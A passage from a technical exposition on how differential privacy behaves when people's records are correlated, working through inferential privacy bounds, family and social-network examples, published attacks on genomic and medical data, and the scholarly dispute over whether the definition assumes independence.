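The warfarin model exposed strangers through a fact of human biology that applied to all of them. A release can also expose a specific outsider because the data include that person's relatives or friends. An observer who knows how the records are linked can use each one to infer something about the outsider. Noise that hides what each record reveals on its own may be too weak to hide what the records reveal in combination.

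### Odds before and after a release

Inferential privacy limits how much a release can change an observer's beliefs about a person. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) defines it using odds. A mechanism gives a person ν-inferential privacy if no output can multiply or divide the observer's odds that the person has some trait by more than e^ν. Unlike ε, ν depends on how the observer thinks people's records are related.

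Bayes' rule shows what determines ν. If S is a set of possible outputs, then

Pr[1 | S] ÷ Pr[0 | S] = (Pr[S | 1] ÷ Pr[S | 0]) × (Pr[1] ÷ Pr[0]).

The odds after the release are the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the output is if the person has the trait. So e^ν is the largest value that this multiplier can take. To calculate it, write y for everybody else's records, and average over all the values y might have:

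Pr[S | 1] = Σ Pr[y | 1] × Pr[M(1, y) ∈ S]

Pr[S | 0] = Σ Pr[y | 0] × Pr[M(0, y) ∈ S]

If people's records are independent, the person's trait doesn't affect the probability of y, so Pr[y | 1] and Pr[y | 0] are equal and the two sums have the same weights. Neighbouring datasets here differ in the contents of one record, so differential privacy keeps each pair of matching terms within a factor of e^ε. The sums are therefore within the same factor, and ν is at most ε. It equals ε in the worst case, where the observer already knows the records that make the mechanism most revealing. Machanavajjhala (2012) adds a converse in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, a set of lecture slides named after the earlier paper. If a mechanism limits the odds in this way for every observer who treats people as independent, it must be differentially private.

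If the records are correlated, the two sums weight the datasets differently. The top sum puts most of its weight on datasets in which the relatives have the trait, and the bottom sum on datasets in which they lack it. Those datasets may differ in many records at once, but ε limits the effect of changing only one record.

### Twins and clones

Ghosh and Kleinberg begin with Athena and her identical twin Adina, whose records always match. The observer therefore only has to tell whether both twins have the trait or neither does. These two cases differ in two records, so group privacy gives Athena a ν of 2ε, even though a dataset in which only one twin has the trait never occurs. With n identical people in the data, her ν is nε.

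At ε = 0.1, if Athena has a twin in the data, a 50% belief about her could rise to 55% instead of 52.5%.

The leak can grow even when the records don't match exactly. In *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Correlated Data*, Lange, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on the leak for any fixed number of arbitrarily correlated records. They show that the limit is tight, so improving on it requires knowing more about the correlation. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) concludes more generally that differential privacy may protect people less than advertised when the observer has a stronger statistical model of the data. Whether that is a fault in the guarantee is a separate dispute.

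### A person with no record

Athena is in the data in the examples of twins and clones. Ghosh and Kleinberg do not state a separate result for someone who is not in the data, but one follows from the same algebra.

Suppose Bob has no record, and his trait is correlated with the records of k members. Suppose also that the other members' records, taken together, are independent of his trait. For any fixed values of those other records, group privacy guarantees that changing all k correlated records changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(kε). Averaging over the other records cannot increase this factor, because their joint distribution is the same whether or not Bob has the trait. Bob's ν is therefore at most kε.

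A noisy count reaches this limit if the k records all match Bob's trait. Staying out would therefore lower Athena's ν by exactly ε, the amount her own record would have added. Her ν would fall from 2ε to ε if her twin were in the data, and from nε to (n − 1)ε if her n − 1 clones were.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala use the example of a contagious disease that infects either all ten members of Bob's family or none of them. Suppose Bob stays out of the data but his nine relatives take part, and the curator publishes how many of the nine are ill. The true count is either 0 or 9. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise has a scale of 2. An observer who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the family has the disease would update as follows:

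| Published count | How many times as likely if the family is ill | Belief that Bob is ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0.011 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 2.4% |
| 4.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 9 or more | 90 | 91% |

The 90 in the bottom row is e^(9 × 0.5). Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 90 gives odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%. This result is common if the family is ill, because half of all releases will then show a count of 9 or more. If Bob had taken part too, the highest possible belief would have been 94%.

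The observer needs to know which family the count describes and that the disease spreads through whole households. Without knowing how the disease spreads, the observer could infer nothing about Bob from his relatives' illness, and the belief would stay at 10%. An observer who already knew that all nine relatives were ill would also learn nothing from the release, because they would already have worked out Bob's condition.

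### When relatives and friends are imperfect clues

The noise sets the limit of kε, but the relatives' records also limit the leak, because a noisy summary of them cannot reveal more about Bob than publishing them in full would. Suppose Bob lives away from home, so he has an 80% chance of being ill if his family is and no chance otherwise. A count of 9 or more would then raise the observer's belief that he is ill from 8% to 73%, and no release about the relatives could raise it above 80%.

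Political opinions among friends work in a similar way. Gehrke, Lui and Pass (2011), in *Towards Privacy for Social Networks*, imagine a network of 200-person cliques. In each clique, at least 80% of people support the same party, but the two parties are about equally popular overall. The curator publishes the share of Democrats in each clique at ε = 0.1, which requires Laplace noise with a scale of only five percentage points. If the true share is 80%, the noise pushes the published figure below half in about 0.1% of releases. So anyone who knows a person's clique can guess that person's party correctly almost 80% of the time.

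Gehrke and colleagues point out that this can happen to someone who chose to leave their information out, because the records of the other 199 people in the clique would give nearly the same result. The observer's odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 4 to 1, a factor of 4, whereas a single record at ε = 0.1 can change them by a factor of at most 1.105. The limit for 200 records that change together is much higher, at e^20, or about 485 million. The odds rise no further here because even an exact list of the friends' opinions would leave one guess in five wrong.

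Adding enough noise to protect any 200 people together might not fix this. Gehrke and colleagues argue that friends of friends also carry information about a person, and there are usually far more of them than friends. Each is a weaker clue, though, so it is not obvious whether their numbers make up for that.

### Zeus and his descendants

Ghosh and Kleinberg examine this trade-off with an imaginary dataset of Zeus and all his descendants. Zeus has a 50% chance of having the trait, and each child matches its parent with probability p, which is more than 50%. They ask whether Zeus has more to fear from a few close relatives or from a "diffuse 'dragnet'" of distant ones.

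Their formula gives the exact worst case. The figures below apply it at ε = 0.1 to a family in which everyone has two children, so ten generations contain 2,046 descendants.

| Chance that a child matches its parent | Zeus's ν with two children in the data | Zeus's ν with ten generations in the data | Highest belief about Zeus, starting from 50%, with ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 54% |
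| 70% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 4.25 | 98.6% |

If Zeus left his own record out of the dataset, every ν in the table would fall by 0.1. In the bottom row, it would fall from 4.25 to 4.15.

When ε is small, each step down the family tree multiplies the strength of one person's clue by about 2p − 1, while the number of people doubles, so a whole generation counts about 2(2p − 1) times as much as the one before. At p = 60%, this factor is 0.4, and distant descendants hardly matter. At p = 90%, it is 1.6, and each generation counts for more than the last until the combined clues approach a limit. At that p, knowing one child's value for certain would multiply the odds on Zeus by 9, so his two children and all their descendants can multiply them by at most 81.

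The two effects balance at p = 75%. Below that, a curator can make Zeus's ν as small as desired by lowering ε. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that this is impossible above 75% if the family can be arbitrarily large. At p = 90%, enough generations will push Zeus's ν above 4.1, however small ε is. Ghosh and Kleinberg borrowed the mathematics from the physics of magnets, in which a slight outside force can align a whole material if neighbouring particles influence each other strongly enough. They also show that, for some patterns of correlation, raising ε from 0.19 to 0.2 could raise ν from 0.2 to 20.

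These are worst cases over every possible output. To reach 98.6%, the observer would have to see a noisy total of at least 2,047, which would suggest that the entire family has the trait. With that many people, this would practically never happen, and more ordinary totals would change the observer's belief less. In Bob's family, the worst case was also common.

However, the ordinary mechanism, which adds Laplace noise to a total, can produce the worst cases. The theorem behind the table covers "positively affiliated" data, in which one person's having the trait never makes another less likely to have it, whatever the remaining records contain. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that for such data, no ε-differentially private mechanism has a higher ν than the ordinary one.

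A curator cannot establish that data are safe by checking people two at a time. Suppose the data contain ten pairs of people, and the two people in each pair give different answers to a yes/no question if Bob has a trait but the same answer if he doesn't. No single answer reveals anything about Bob. But the number of pairs who disagree is 10 if he has the trait and 0 if he doesn't, so publishing that number with noise at ε = 0.1 gives Bob a ν of 1. A noisy count of the yes answers would give him a ν of only about 0.23. This example simplifies one that Ghosh and Kleinberg constructed to make this point and do not present as realistic.

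When the records form a single line instead of a branching tree, the clues get weaker. *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (Massny, Bitar and colleagues, 2026) studies a sequence of yes/no records in which each depends on the one before, as in a log of someone's activity. It measures how much the later records reveal about one that the curator has deleted on request. This measure has the same form as inferential privacy, and the deleted record is in the same position as a non-member's.

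In Massny and colleagues' numerical example, a no is followed by a yes 1% of the time, and a yes is followed by a no 80% of the time. The next record is therefore 20 times as likely to be a yes if the deleted record was a yes as if it was a no. This factor falls to 4.0 for the record two places later, then to 1.6 and 1.1 for the two after that. If the curator publishes records exactly, as they assume, records beyond the nearest visible one add nothing, because they depend on the deleted record only through the nearest one. With noisy releases they could add something, since the noise leaves the nearest record uncertain.

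### The influence matrix

Real families and friendships rarely form trees, so Ghosh and Kleinberg also prove a limit that applies to any pattern of correlation, as long as the correlation is weak enough.

They measure one person's influence on another by changing the first person's record while holding fixed the records of everyone except those two. The influence is half the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which this can change the probability of any fact about the second person's record. For example, if changing a brother's record can at most raise a woman's chance of illness from 10% to 12%, the factor is 1.2 and his influence on her is about 0.09. These numbers form a table called the influence matrix. Each person's row lists everyone else's influence on them, and its sum measures how strongly their record depends on other people's.

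If every member has the same ε and every row sums to at most 1 − δ, the theorem gives

ν ≤ 2ε/δ.

This δ measures how far below 1 the row sums stay. It is unrelated to the δ in (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which allows for a small chance of failure.

| Largest row sum | δ | Limit on ν | Limit at ε = 0.1 | A belief of 50% could rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2ε | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4ε | 0.4 | 60% |
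| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20ε | 2 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 200ε | 20 | almost 100% |

A row sum of 0 means the records are independent. The true leak is then ε, so the theorem's bound is twice as large as it needs to be even in the simplest case.

The limit grows because influence passes from person to person. With row sums of 0.5, direct influences contribute 0.5, those through one other person contribute 0.25, those through two contribute 0.125, and so on. Counting the person's own record as 1, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 2, or 1/δ. With row sums of 0.9, the total is 10. With row sums of 1, each step would add another 1, so the total would be infinite and the theorem would give no limit.

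A regulator could use the theorem to choose ε from a target ν. Suppose the target is at most 0.1 for everyone, in a population whose row sums reach 0.9. Setting ε at 0.005 would guarantee this, but a simple count would then need Laplace noise of scale 200, compared with 10 at ε = 0.1. The regulator would also need to know the influences, which include every route by which an observer might connect two people.

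Row sums can exceed 1 without people being badly exposed. Athena's record is certain once the observer knows Adina's, so the twins' influence on each other is infinite, yet ν is only 2ε. In Zeus's family, the theorem gives no limit at p = 70%, although the exact figure for Zeus was 0.44. At p = 60%, it gives a limit of 1.25, while the exact figure is at most 0.20 for anybody in the family. Ghosh and Kleinberg would have got a limit of about 0.5, because their value for the influence between any parent and child in such a tree would be 0.20 here. By their own definition, that is correct for the influence on a childless person, but if someone has a parent and two children, each of the three has an influence of 0.28 on that person.

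The simple formula, 2ε/δ, applies to a person outside the data only if no member whose record affects the release has any influence on that person. The theorem has a stricter condition when people have different values of ε. The influences on a person, each multiplied by the ε of the member it comes from, must add up to no more than (1 − δ) times the person's own ε. A non-member's ε is zero, so the sum must be zero too. The formula also gives zero for a non-member, but this doesn't show that every non-member is safe, because it holds only for those who were not at risk from correlated records anyway.

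The theorem's more general form does cover the rest. Write Γ for the influence matrix and I for the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If Γ is small enough (its spectral norm must be below 1), then person i's limit is

νᵢ ≤ 2 Σ φᵢⱼ εⱼ,

where φᵢⱼ is the entry for persons i and j in the inverse of I − Γ. That entry adds up every chain of influence from person j to person i. A non-member's own term drops out, and the members' terms remain.

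Suppose Bob is outside the data and has nine relatives in it. Bob and each relative influence each other by at most 0.1, and there are no other influences. Each φ between Bob and a relative is then at most 0.1/(1 − 9 × 0.1²), or 0.11, and Bob's ν is at most 1.98ε. At ε = 0.1, an observer who started at 50% could reach 55%. The limit of kε, which ignores how weak the links are, would allow 71%. For the contagious disease, the influences are infinite, so the theorem gives no limit, but the kε limit still holds.

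### Friendships that lead to other friendships

So far, the correlations have come from shared genes, infections or opinions. In a social network, one record can also cause others to exist. If Bob befriends Alice, he may meet her friends, who introduce him to theirs. Even if the platform later deletes Bob and Alice's friendship, the other friendships it led to remain.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala simulated this using models of how networks grow. They started with two communities and compared how the network grew with and without a single initial friendship between them. In the forest fire model, each newcomer links to an existing member, then to some of that member's contacts, then to some of theirs. The expected number of links between the two communities was about 119 without the initial friendship and about 240 with it.

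Under edge protection at ε = 0.1, noise of scale 10 would hide a difference of one link in the published count, but not a difference of 121. If every network ended up with exactly the expected count, an observer who chose the nearer of the two figures would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. Real growth is random, so networks that start the same will end up with different counts, and the observer would be wrong more often. The error rate depends on both the noise and how widely the counts vary. The observer would also need a good model of how the network grew.

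Deleting the original friendship before publication would lower the count by only one. To hide its effects, a curator would have to know which later friendships it led to, and the people involved may not know that themselves. Machanavajjhala adds that the difference can grow in proportion to the size of the network, or faster, depending on the model. Noise that was sufficient when the network was small could therefore be too little later, even if ε stays the same.

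In another model that Kifer and Machanavajjhala considered, friendships also end. Over time, chance meetings and break-ups replace the original links and their consequences, so the expected counts with and without the initial friendship move closer together. An observer who sees the network early may still be able to tell whether Bob and Alice were friends, but much later the number of links reveals almost nothing about that, even if the curator publishes the exact figure.

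## Measured leaks through relatives, friends and shared origins

The limits for families and networks are algebraic upper bounds on what correlated records could reveal. Researchers have tested what such records reveal in practice by running attacks on real check-ins, genomes and patient records. Most of their targets were in the dataset, so what the results mean for someone outside it depends on where the observer's information came from.

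### Friends' check-ins

In *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016) tried to use differentially private statistics and a list of people's friends to work out where those people spend their time. They used data from Gowalla, a social network whose users checked in at the places they visited. They kept 6,969 users around New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles who had checked in at least ten times, and the 47,502 friendships among them. Each record held the coordinates of a user's six most visited places.

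The curator in the experiment sorted the records into eight clusters of similar users and published the average record of each cluster with Laplace noise. The observer went after one user at a time and already knew the records of the other 6,968. The attack had four steps:

1. Divide each city into a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each a possible location for the target.
2. For each square, calculate what the cluster averages would be if the target went there, and compare them with the published ones.
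3. Give more weight to squares that many other users visit.
4. Give extra weight to squares near the target's friends.

Friends' places were closer together than those of more distant contacts, and step 4 made the guesses more accurate at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 1. Liu and colleagues measured the leak as the fall in the observer's uncertainty, which began at 8.38 bits, or about 333 equally likely squares. They proved that an observer who treated users as independent could gain at most ε, and found that one who used the friendships gained more. An observer who used the friendships but knew only 3,500 of the other records still gained more than one who knew all 6,968 and ignored friendships. They concluded that the attack violated the guarantee.

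Frank McSherry questioned the experiment in comments on *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post by Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal. He asked which clustering algorithm they had used, why the leak should be zero when ε is zero, and why their graph of the leak had such an odd shape. Liu replied that they had used a published, differentially private version of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Liu added that some information leaks even at ε = 0 to an observer who knows the friendships, because the friendships reveal something. The reply did not explain the shape of the graph.

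The choice of algorithm matters because one person's record can change which clusters other people are assigned to, and the noise has to hide that too. The paper describes ordinary k-means with noise added to the final averages, which is hard to reconcile with Liu's reply.

Liu's answer about ε = 0 is more damaging to the paper's conclusion. A release reveals nothing at ε = 0, so anything the observer gains comes from the friendships and the friends' records, which the observer had before the release. Liu and colleagues counted this gain as part of the leak because they left the friendships out when they calculated the observer's initial uncertainty.

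Suppose, with invented figures, that the friendships narrow the 333 squares to 30 equally likely ones. The observer has gained 3.5 bits before reading the release. At ε = 0.1, the release could raise the probability of the right square from 3.3% to at most 3.7%. That limit holds however closely friends' movements are correlated, because this observer knows every other record. An observer who knows half the records could learn more from the release, because it depends partly on friends' records that this observer doesn't know. The published comparison does not separate that gain from what the friendships alone reveal.

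All the targets were in the dataset. If one had stayed out, an observer with everyone else's records would have learned nothing from the release, but the friends' check-ins would still have pointed to the target's neighbourhood. The experiment is therefore good evidence that friends' raw locations can expose an outsider, but weak evidence that eight noisy averages, each covering about 870 people, can.

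### A family's genomes

Genomes allow a cleaner test because the rules of inheritance are known, and an observer can use them without having seen any relative's DNA. Almadhoun, Ayday and Ulusoy (2020) attacked simple counts in *Differential privacy under dependent tuples*. Later that year, in *Inference attacks against differentially private query results from genomic datasets*, they attacked two statistics that geneticists actually publish: the frequency of the rarer variant at a given position in the DNA, and the chi-square statistic, which measures how strongly a variant is associated with a disease.

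The researchers targeted Manuel Corpas, a biologist who had published his own genome and those of his parents, sister and aunt. They combined the family's data with that of unrelated Europeans from a public database to make a dataset of 164 people, and tried to infer Corpas's variants at 100 positions, known as SNPs. The observer knew who was in the dataset and how they were related, and could ask for statistics about small groups, such as Corpas and his parents.

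At each SNP, a person has zero, one or two copies of the rarer variant. Suppose the noisy answer suggests that Corpas and his parents have five copies between them. Then two of them have two copies and the third has one. An observer who ignores the family tie would give Corpas a two-thirds chance of having two copies. But if both parents had two, he would have inherited two as well, making six in total. So the person with one copy must be a parent, and Corpas must have two.

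Over values of ε from 0.1 to 5, an observer who used the family ties inferred up to 50% more of Corpas's SNPs from variant frequencies than one who ignored them, and up to 40% more from chi-square statistics. For the observer who used the ties, the error in the guesses from frequencies fell by about 70% as ε rose from 0.1 to 5. Having more relatives in the group had always helped an observer who saw simple counts, but with frequencies the parents alone were the most revealing group. Adding the aunt made the guesses worse, because her variants added another unknown to the total and were only a weak clue to Corpas's.

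Adding more than 20 strangers to a group largely stopped variant frequencies from leaking information about Corpas. Strangers helped much less with one of the chi-square mechanisms, which was designed on the assumption that the observer already knew the genomes of the healthy comparison group. An observer can subtract the genomes they know, so those strangers add no uncertainty.

Almadhoun and colleagues describe the additional leak as a violation of the standard guarantee, although group privacy already allows three relatives' records together to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(3ε), which is about 3.3 million at ε = 5. The experiment also covers only one family, and the observer receives answers about groups as small as two or three people, which a careful curator might refuse to provide.

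Corpas was a member, so every total included his own variants. If he had stayed out, the observer could still have asked for his parents' total for a variant. If they have four copies, he must have two, and if they have none, he has none. If they have three, he is equally likely to have one or two. Suppose the curator adds Laplace noise to the parents' total, which one person can change by up to 2. At ε = 5, the top of the range that Almadhoun and colleagues tested, the noise has a scale of 0.4, and rounding the answer gives the true total at least 71% of the time. A non-member with both parents in the data is then badly exposed. At ε = 0.1, the bottom of the range, the scale is 20 for a total that cannot exceed four, so the non-member is hardly exposed.

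The researchers also used the variants they had inferred for their target to test whether he was among the 40 patients in a separate disease study. When both datasets used ε = 5, they could detect his membership about 80% of the time after 170 queries, while wrongly flagging 10% of people who were not patients in the study. When the first dataset used an ε below 2, the detection rate never passed 70%, even after 250 queries.

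### Pooled DNA and the relative who stayed out

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier form of the membership test in that second stage, developed partly for forensic work. The observer has one person's genome, the variant frequencies in a pool of many people's DNA, and the frequencies in the general population. At each SNP, the observer checks whether the person is closer to the pool or to the population. If a variant has a frequency of 50% in the population and 52% in the pool, someone with two copies (100%) is two percentage points closer to the pool than to the population. One SNP is very weak evidence, but hundreds of thousands together can show that a person is in the pool, even if they contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

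Genetic studies had routinely published such frequencies for groups of patients because researchers believed that averaging over many people hid each individual. After the paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, restricted access to the frequencies. These were exact, so they were not differentially private.

Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, worked out how the test behaves when the person is absent but a relative took part. They use a regression coefficient to measure how closely a person's variants follow the differences between the sample's allele frequencies and the population's. Its expected value is 1 for a member of the sample and 0 for an unrelated outsider. For an outsider with one relative in the sample, the expected value is the fraction of DNA the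 two share by descent, so a value near one-half suggests that a parent, child or full sibling took part.

Their formula also gives the largest sample in which the signal can still be detected. The table assumes 50,000 independent SNPs, exactly known population frequencies and a 5% false alarm rate. The figures for relatives extend Visscher and Hill's calculation for members.

| Person whose genome the observer has | Expected coefficient | Largest sample in which the test detects the link 80% of the time |
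|---|---|---|
| A member | 1 | about 8,000 people |
| A member's parent, child or full sibling | 1/2 | about 2,000 |
| A member's grandchild or half-sibling | 1/4 | about 500 |
| A member's first cousin | 1/8 | about 130 |

If the observer has to estimate the population's frequencies from a reference group no larger than the sample, these sizes are halved.

Coefficients for several relatives add up, so a person who stayed out of a study can also be mistaken for a participant. If a woman did not join but both her parents did, and they are unrelated to each other, her expected coefficient is one-half plus one-half, the same as a participant's. An observer relying on this coefficient would conclude that she took part and, if everyone in the sample had a particular disease, that she had it too.

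When the observer correctly detects a sibling, the woman can still be harmed, because her sibling's disease, if hereditary, raises the estimate of her own risk. *My sister's keeper*, a 2008 study of what siblings' genomes reveal about each other, noted that a new US law against genetic discrimination would restrain employers and insurers, but that genetic tests could still affect premiums for life, disability and long-term care insurance.

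Later attacks have needed less information about the target. In 2019 the National Institutes of Health reopened most summary results to the public. One argument for this was that having someone's genome is already a more serious breach of their privacy than a membership test could be. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* (2021) weakened that argument with a method that does not require anyone's genome. The method looks for signs that the data contain a rare sequence of linked variants. Since relatives share such sequences, a match can point to a family as well as to one person. *Assessing and mitigating privacy risks of sparse, noisy genotypes by local alignment* (2023) treats searching for a person's relatives through partial matches as a distinct type of attack. In 2025, *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* described how to rebuild genomes from the summary statistics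 of beacons, services that let researchers check whether any genome in a dataset has a given variant. A rebuilt genome would also partly reveal the genomes of the person's parents, siblings and children.

Differential privacy would limit what these tests reveal about an absent relative, but the noise required could be far larger than the statistics themselves. One person can change each of 50,000 variant counts by up to 2, so publishing all of them at a total ε of 1 would require Laplace noise of scale 100,000 on each count, even though no count in a sample of 1,000 people can exceed 2,000.

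Curators need far less noise if they publish fewer SNPs. *Privacy-preserving verification of preprocessing in federated learning for genomic data*, from March 2026, measured membership attacks on a dataset of 400 people and a synthetic one of 2,504. With 100 SNPs and ε = 3, the attack detected fewer than 5% of members at a false alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than guessing. It did better with more SNPs, but at ε = 3 it still detected fewer than 40% of members in the smaller dataset. These figures are for members, and an absent sibling should be harder to detect because the signal is half as strong. However, an outsider with several close relatives in the data could be as easy to detect as a member.

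### Patients from the same hospital

People can also have correlated records because they come from the same place. *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference* (Humphries, Oya and colleagues, 2020) studied how this affects attacks on machine-learning models. Models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so in the paper's main attack, the observer guesses that a person's record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below some threshold.

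They scored an attack by its advantage, the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags. If members and non-members are independent draws from one population, differential privacy limits the advantage to about

(e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1),

which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 24 at ε = 0.5 and 46 at ε = 1. Earlier experiments had created this situation by splitting a dataset at random. Humphries and colleagues split the data by origin instead. They trained neural networks with differential privacy, using a range of values for ε and a δ of 10⁻⁵, and compared each result with a random split of the same records.

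| Members | Non-members | Advantage compared with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from one of four hospitals or institutions (123 to 303 people) | Patients from the other three | Much higher |
| 423 pupils at a Portuguese school | 226 pupils at another school | Higher |
| 10,000 hospital records from one region of Texas | 10,000 from other regions | Modestly higher |
| 10,000 records from one extract of US census data | 10,000 from an extract by other researchers | Much higher |

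In the census comparison, lowering ε did little to stop the attack. Both extracts came from the same source, so the observer was partly detecting differences in how researchers had selected their records.

More artificial splits produced larger effects. When an algorithm put dissimilar people in the two groups, the advantage was close to perfect at ε of 1 or more. In an invented population designed to show the worst case, it exceeded 80 points at ε = 0.5, more than three times the limit for independent data. Bias in a single attribute could matter more than ε. A model trained only on women at ε = 0.01 was about as vulnerable as one trained without noise on equal numbers of men and women. With mostly male training data, however, the attack did worse than chance. The model predicted income, which was easier for women, so it made smaller errors on the non-members, half of whom were women.

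These results are consistent with the definition of differential privacy, and Humphries and colleagues write that they do not show a flaw in it. The definition compares two training sets that differ in one record. In the hospital experiment, the training set comes either entirely from Cleveland or entirely from somewhere else, so an observer deciding whether a Cleveland patient is a member is choosing between training sets that differ in every record. With 303 patients at ε = 0.1, group privacy allows the probability of an output to differ between the two sets by a factor of up to e^30.3, or about 14 trillion.

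Measuring what a patient gains by declining requires a comparison with other patients at the same hospital. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack at ε = 0.1 flags 70% of the Cleveland patients who took part and 30% of patients elsewhere, a measured advantage of 40 points. The attack must also flag at least 65% of the Cleveland patients who declined, because the 5-point limit does apply to two groups drawn independently from the same hospital. Most of the 40 points therefore come from detecting that someone resembles Cleveland's patients, and those who declined resemble them just as much.

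Humphries and colleagues did not run the attack on such people, but one of their checks supports this reading. They tested the models on 2,500 people who were not in the training data but had the same mix of men and women as the members. The models were about as accurate for them as for members, especially at low ε, so an attack based on the model's errors would have trouble telling the two groups apart. The same check can mislead a hospital that has only its own patients' records. Its model will seem about equally accurate for members and non-members, and the hospital will not see how easily an observer can separate its patients from everyone else.

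The observer in these experiments did not know which hospital had supplied the training data. In practice, a hospital often announces that it has built a model, and an observer could then compare a person's record with what is known about that hospital's patients, without using the model. An observer who flagged someone who had declined to take part would be wrong that their record was in the training data, but might correctly infer where they had been treated.

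## Whether differential privacy assumes that people are independent

To explain the leak they found in friends' check-ins, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal wrote in a 2016 blog post that differential privacy "implicitly assumes" that the records in a database, each from a different person, are independent. Other researchers insist that it assumes nothing about the data. Tschantz and colleagues, who traced the history of this dispute, write that both sides accept the same theorems.

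Another version of the claim, which Cuff and Yu stated in 2016, is that the definition in effect assumes an observer who already knows every record but one. If the records are independent, or if the observer knows that much, ε does limit how far a release can change the observer's beliefs about a person. The two sides disagree about whether such a limit was ever part of differential privacy's guarantee.

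### Evidence that a person took part

Kifer and Machanavajjhala started the dispute in 2011 with "No Free Lunch in Data Privacy", which set out to correct popular claims about differential privacy. The first was that it makes no assumptions about how the data arose. They argued that a good privacy definition should hide evidence that a person took part in the process that produced the data, and that deleting the person's record may leave some of it behind. For example, if Bob introduces Alice to Charlie on a social network, Alice and Charlie's friendship stays in the data after the curator deletes Bob's record.

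Kifer and Machanavajjhala believed that a single record can hold all the evidence of someone's participation only when records are independent. They therefore called independence "a good rule of thumb" for judging when differential privacy is suitable. This is sound but limited advice about choosing a tool.

In their next paper, in 2012, they went further and promised to prove that differential privacy "assumes independence between records". They stated the result more carefully in the 2014 journal version. If records are correlated, some differentially private mechanisms allow an observer's odds on a person's secret to change by more than a set limit. This theorem concerns inferential privacy, which differential privacy does not guarantee. In later work on the census, Kifer and colleagues themselves called comparisons of beliefs before and after a release problematic, because these treat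 anything learned as a privacy violation, even the fact that smoking causes cancer.

Other researchers repeated the claim without the qualifications. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that differential privacy "is built on the assumption" of independent records. A year later, Zhu and colleagues described observers using correlations to violate the definition of differential privacy. An observer cannot violate the definition, because it concerns only how the mechanism's output probabilities depend on its input.

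### Secrets from a person and secrets about a person

In the comments on the 2016 blog post, Frank McSherry said that the sentence about independence was untrue and that other people would copy it. He wrote that differential privacy still provides its guarantee when records are correlated. The guarantee limits what happens as a result of someone contributing their data. A secret can still come out, because other people may already have disclosed enough for an observer to work it out.

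McSherry distinguished between data *from* a person and data *about* a person, and said that differential privacy hides only the first. A man's answers to a health survey come from him. His risk of an inherited disease is a fact about him, but his sister's DNA also reveals something of that risk.

Under this distinction, a non-member has no secrets for the mechanism to protect, because they contributed no data. Any protection they get is a side effect of protecting someone else, as with the wife's social security number in the Enron email.

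Mittal accepted the distinction but thought it left out the most important cases. He replied that the stronger definitions he and others had proposed seem to reduce to ordinary differential privacy when withholding a record is enough to keep a secret, but that it often isn't enough in social, communication and genetic data. For example, removing his own genome from a database might not protect him if a close relative's genome were still there. Mittal said that system designers were applying differential privacy without checking whether withholding a record would keep the secret, so users might not get the protection they expected.

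McSherry agreed about the genome, but asked whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to keep their own genes secret. He also suggested a new abstract for the paper, which kept the finding that readers can learn overly specific information from correlated records but dropped the claim that the guarantee depends on independence.

By then, the two men agreed on most of the facts. Mittal was right that people expect more from the guarantee than it provides, especially with genetic data. But a user's mistaken expectation is not an assumption in the definition. McSherry's abstract would have conveyed the same warning without the error.

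McSherry overstated the guarantee too. He wrote that no disclosures or other bad things happen as a result of taking part, but the definition allows any outcome to become up to e^ε times as likely. At ε = 3, the chance of a disclosure could rise from 1% to 20%.

### Ada and Byron

Tschantz, Sen and Datta resolve the dispute by separating causation from correlation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, but his do not affect hers. Whether each of them has the disease determines what they tell the survey. Their answers become their records, which affect the published result.

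Tschantz and colleagues distinguish a person's status from their record because one can change without the other. For example, lying or leaving her answer blank would change Ada's record but not her genes.

They also distinguish between setting a value and observing it. Setting a value means forcing it from outside, as in a randomised experiment. Suppose a scientist could flip a coin and give Byron the disease if it came up heads. His record would change, but nothing about Ada would, and his status would no longer be a clue to hers because it would depend on the coin. Observing a value means learning it when nobody has interfered with it. If Byron has the disease in that case, Ada probably does too, so an observer would expect both records to be positive.

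A programmer can read or overwrite a stored record while a program is running. Reading the record shows what answer the participant gave. Overwriting it changes the count the program then calculates, but not the participant's answer.

Suppose that Byron's disease status always matches Ada's, that both answer truthfully unless someone alters their record, and that the survey publishes, at ε = 0.1, the number of people with the disease. The table compares a positive value with a negative one.

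| What differs | Records that differ as a result | Largest factor by which the probability of a result can change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sets Ada's record | Ada's | 1.105 |
| Someone sets Byron's record | Byron's | 1.105 |
| Someone sets Byron's status | Byron's | 1.105 |
| Someone sets Ada's status | both | 1.221 |
| An observer learns either person's status or record | both | 1.221 |

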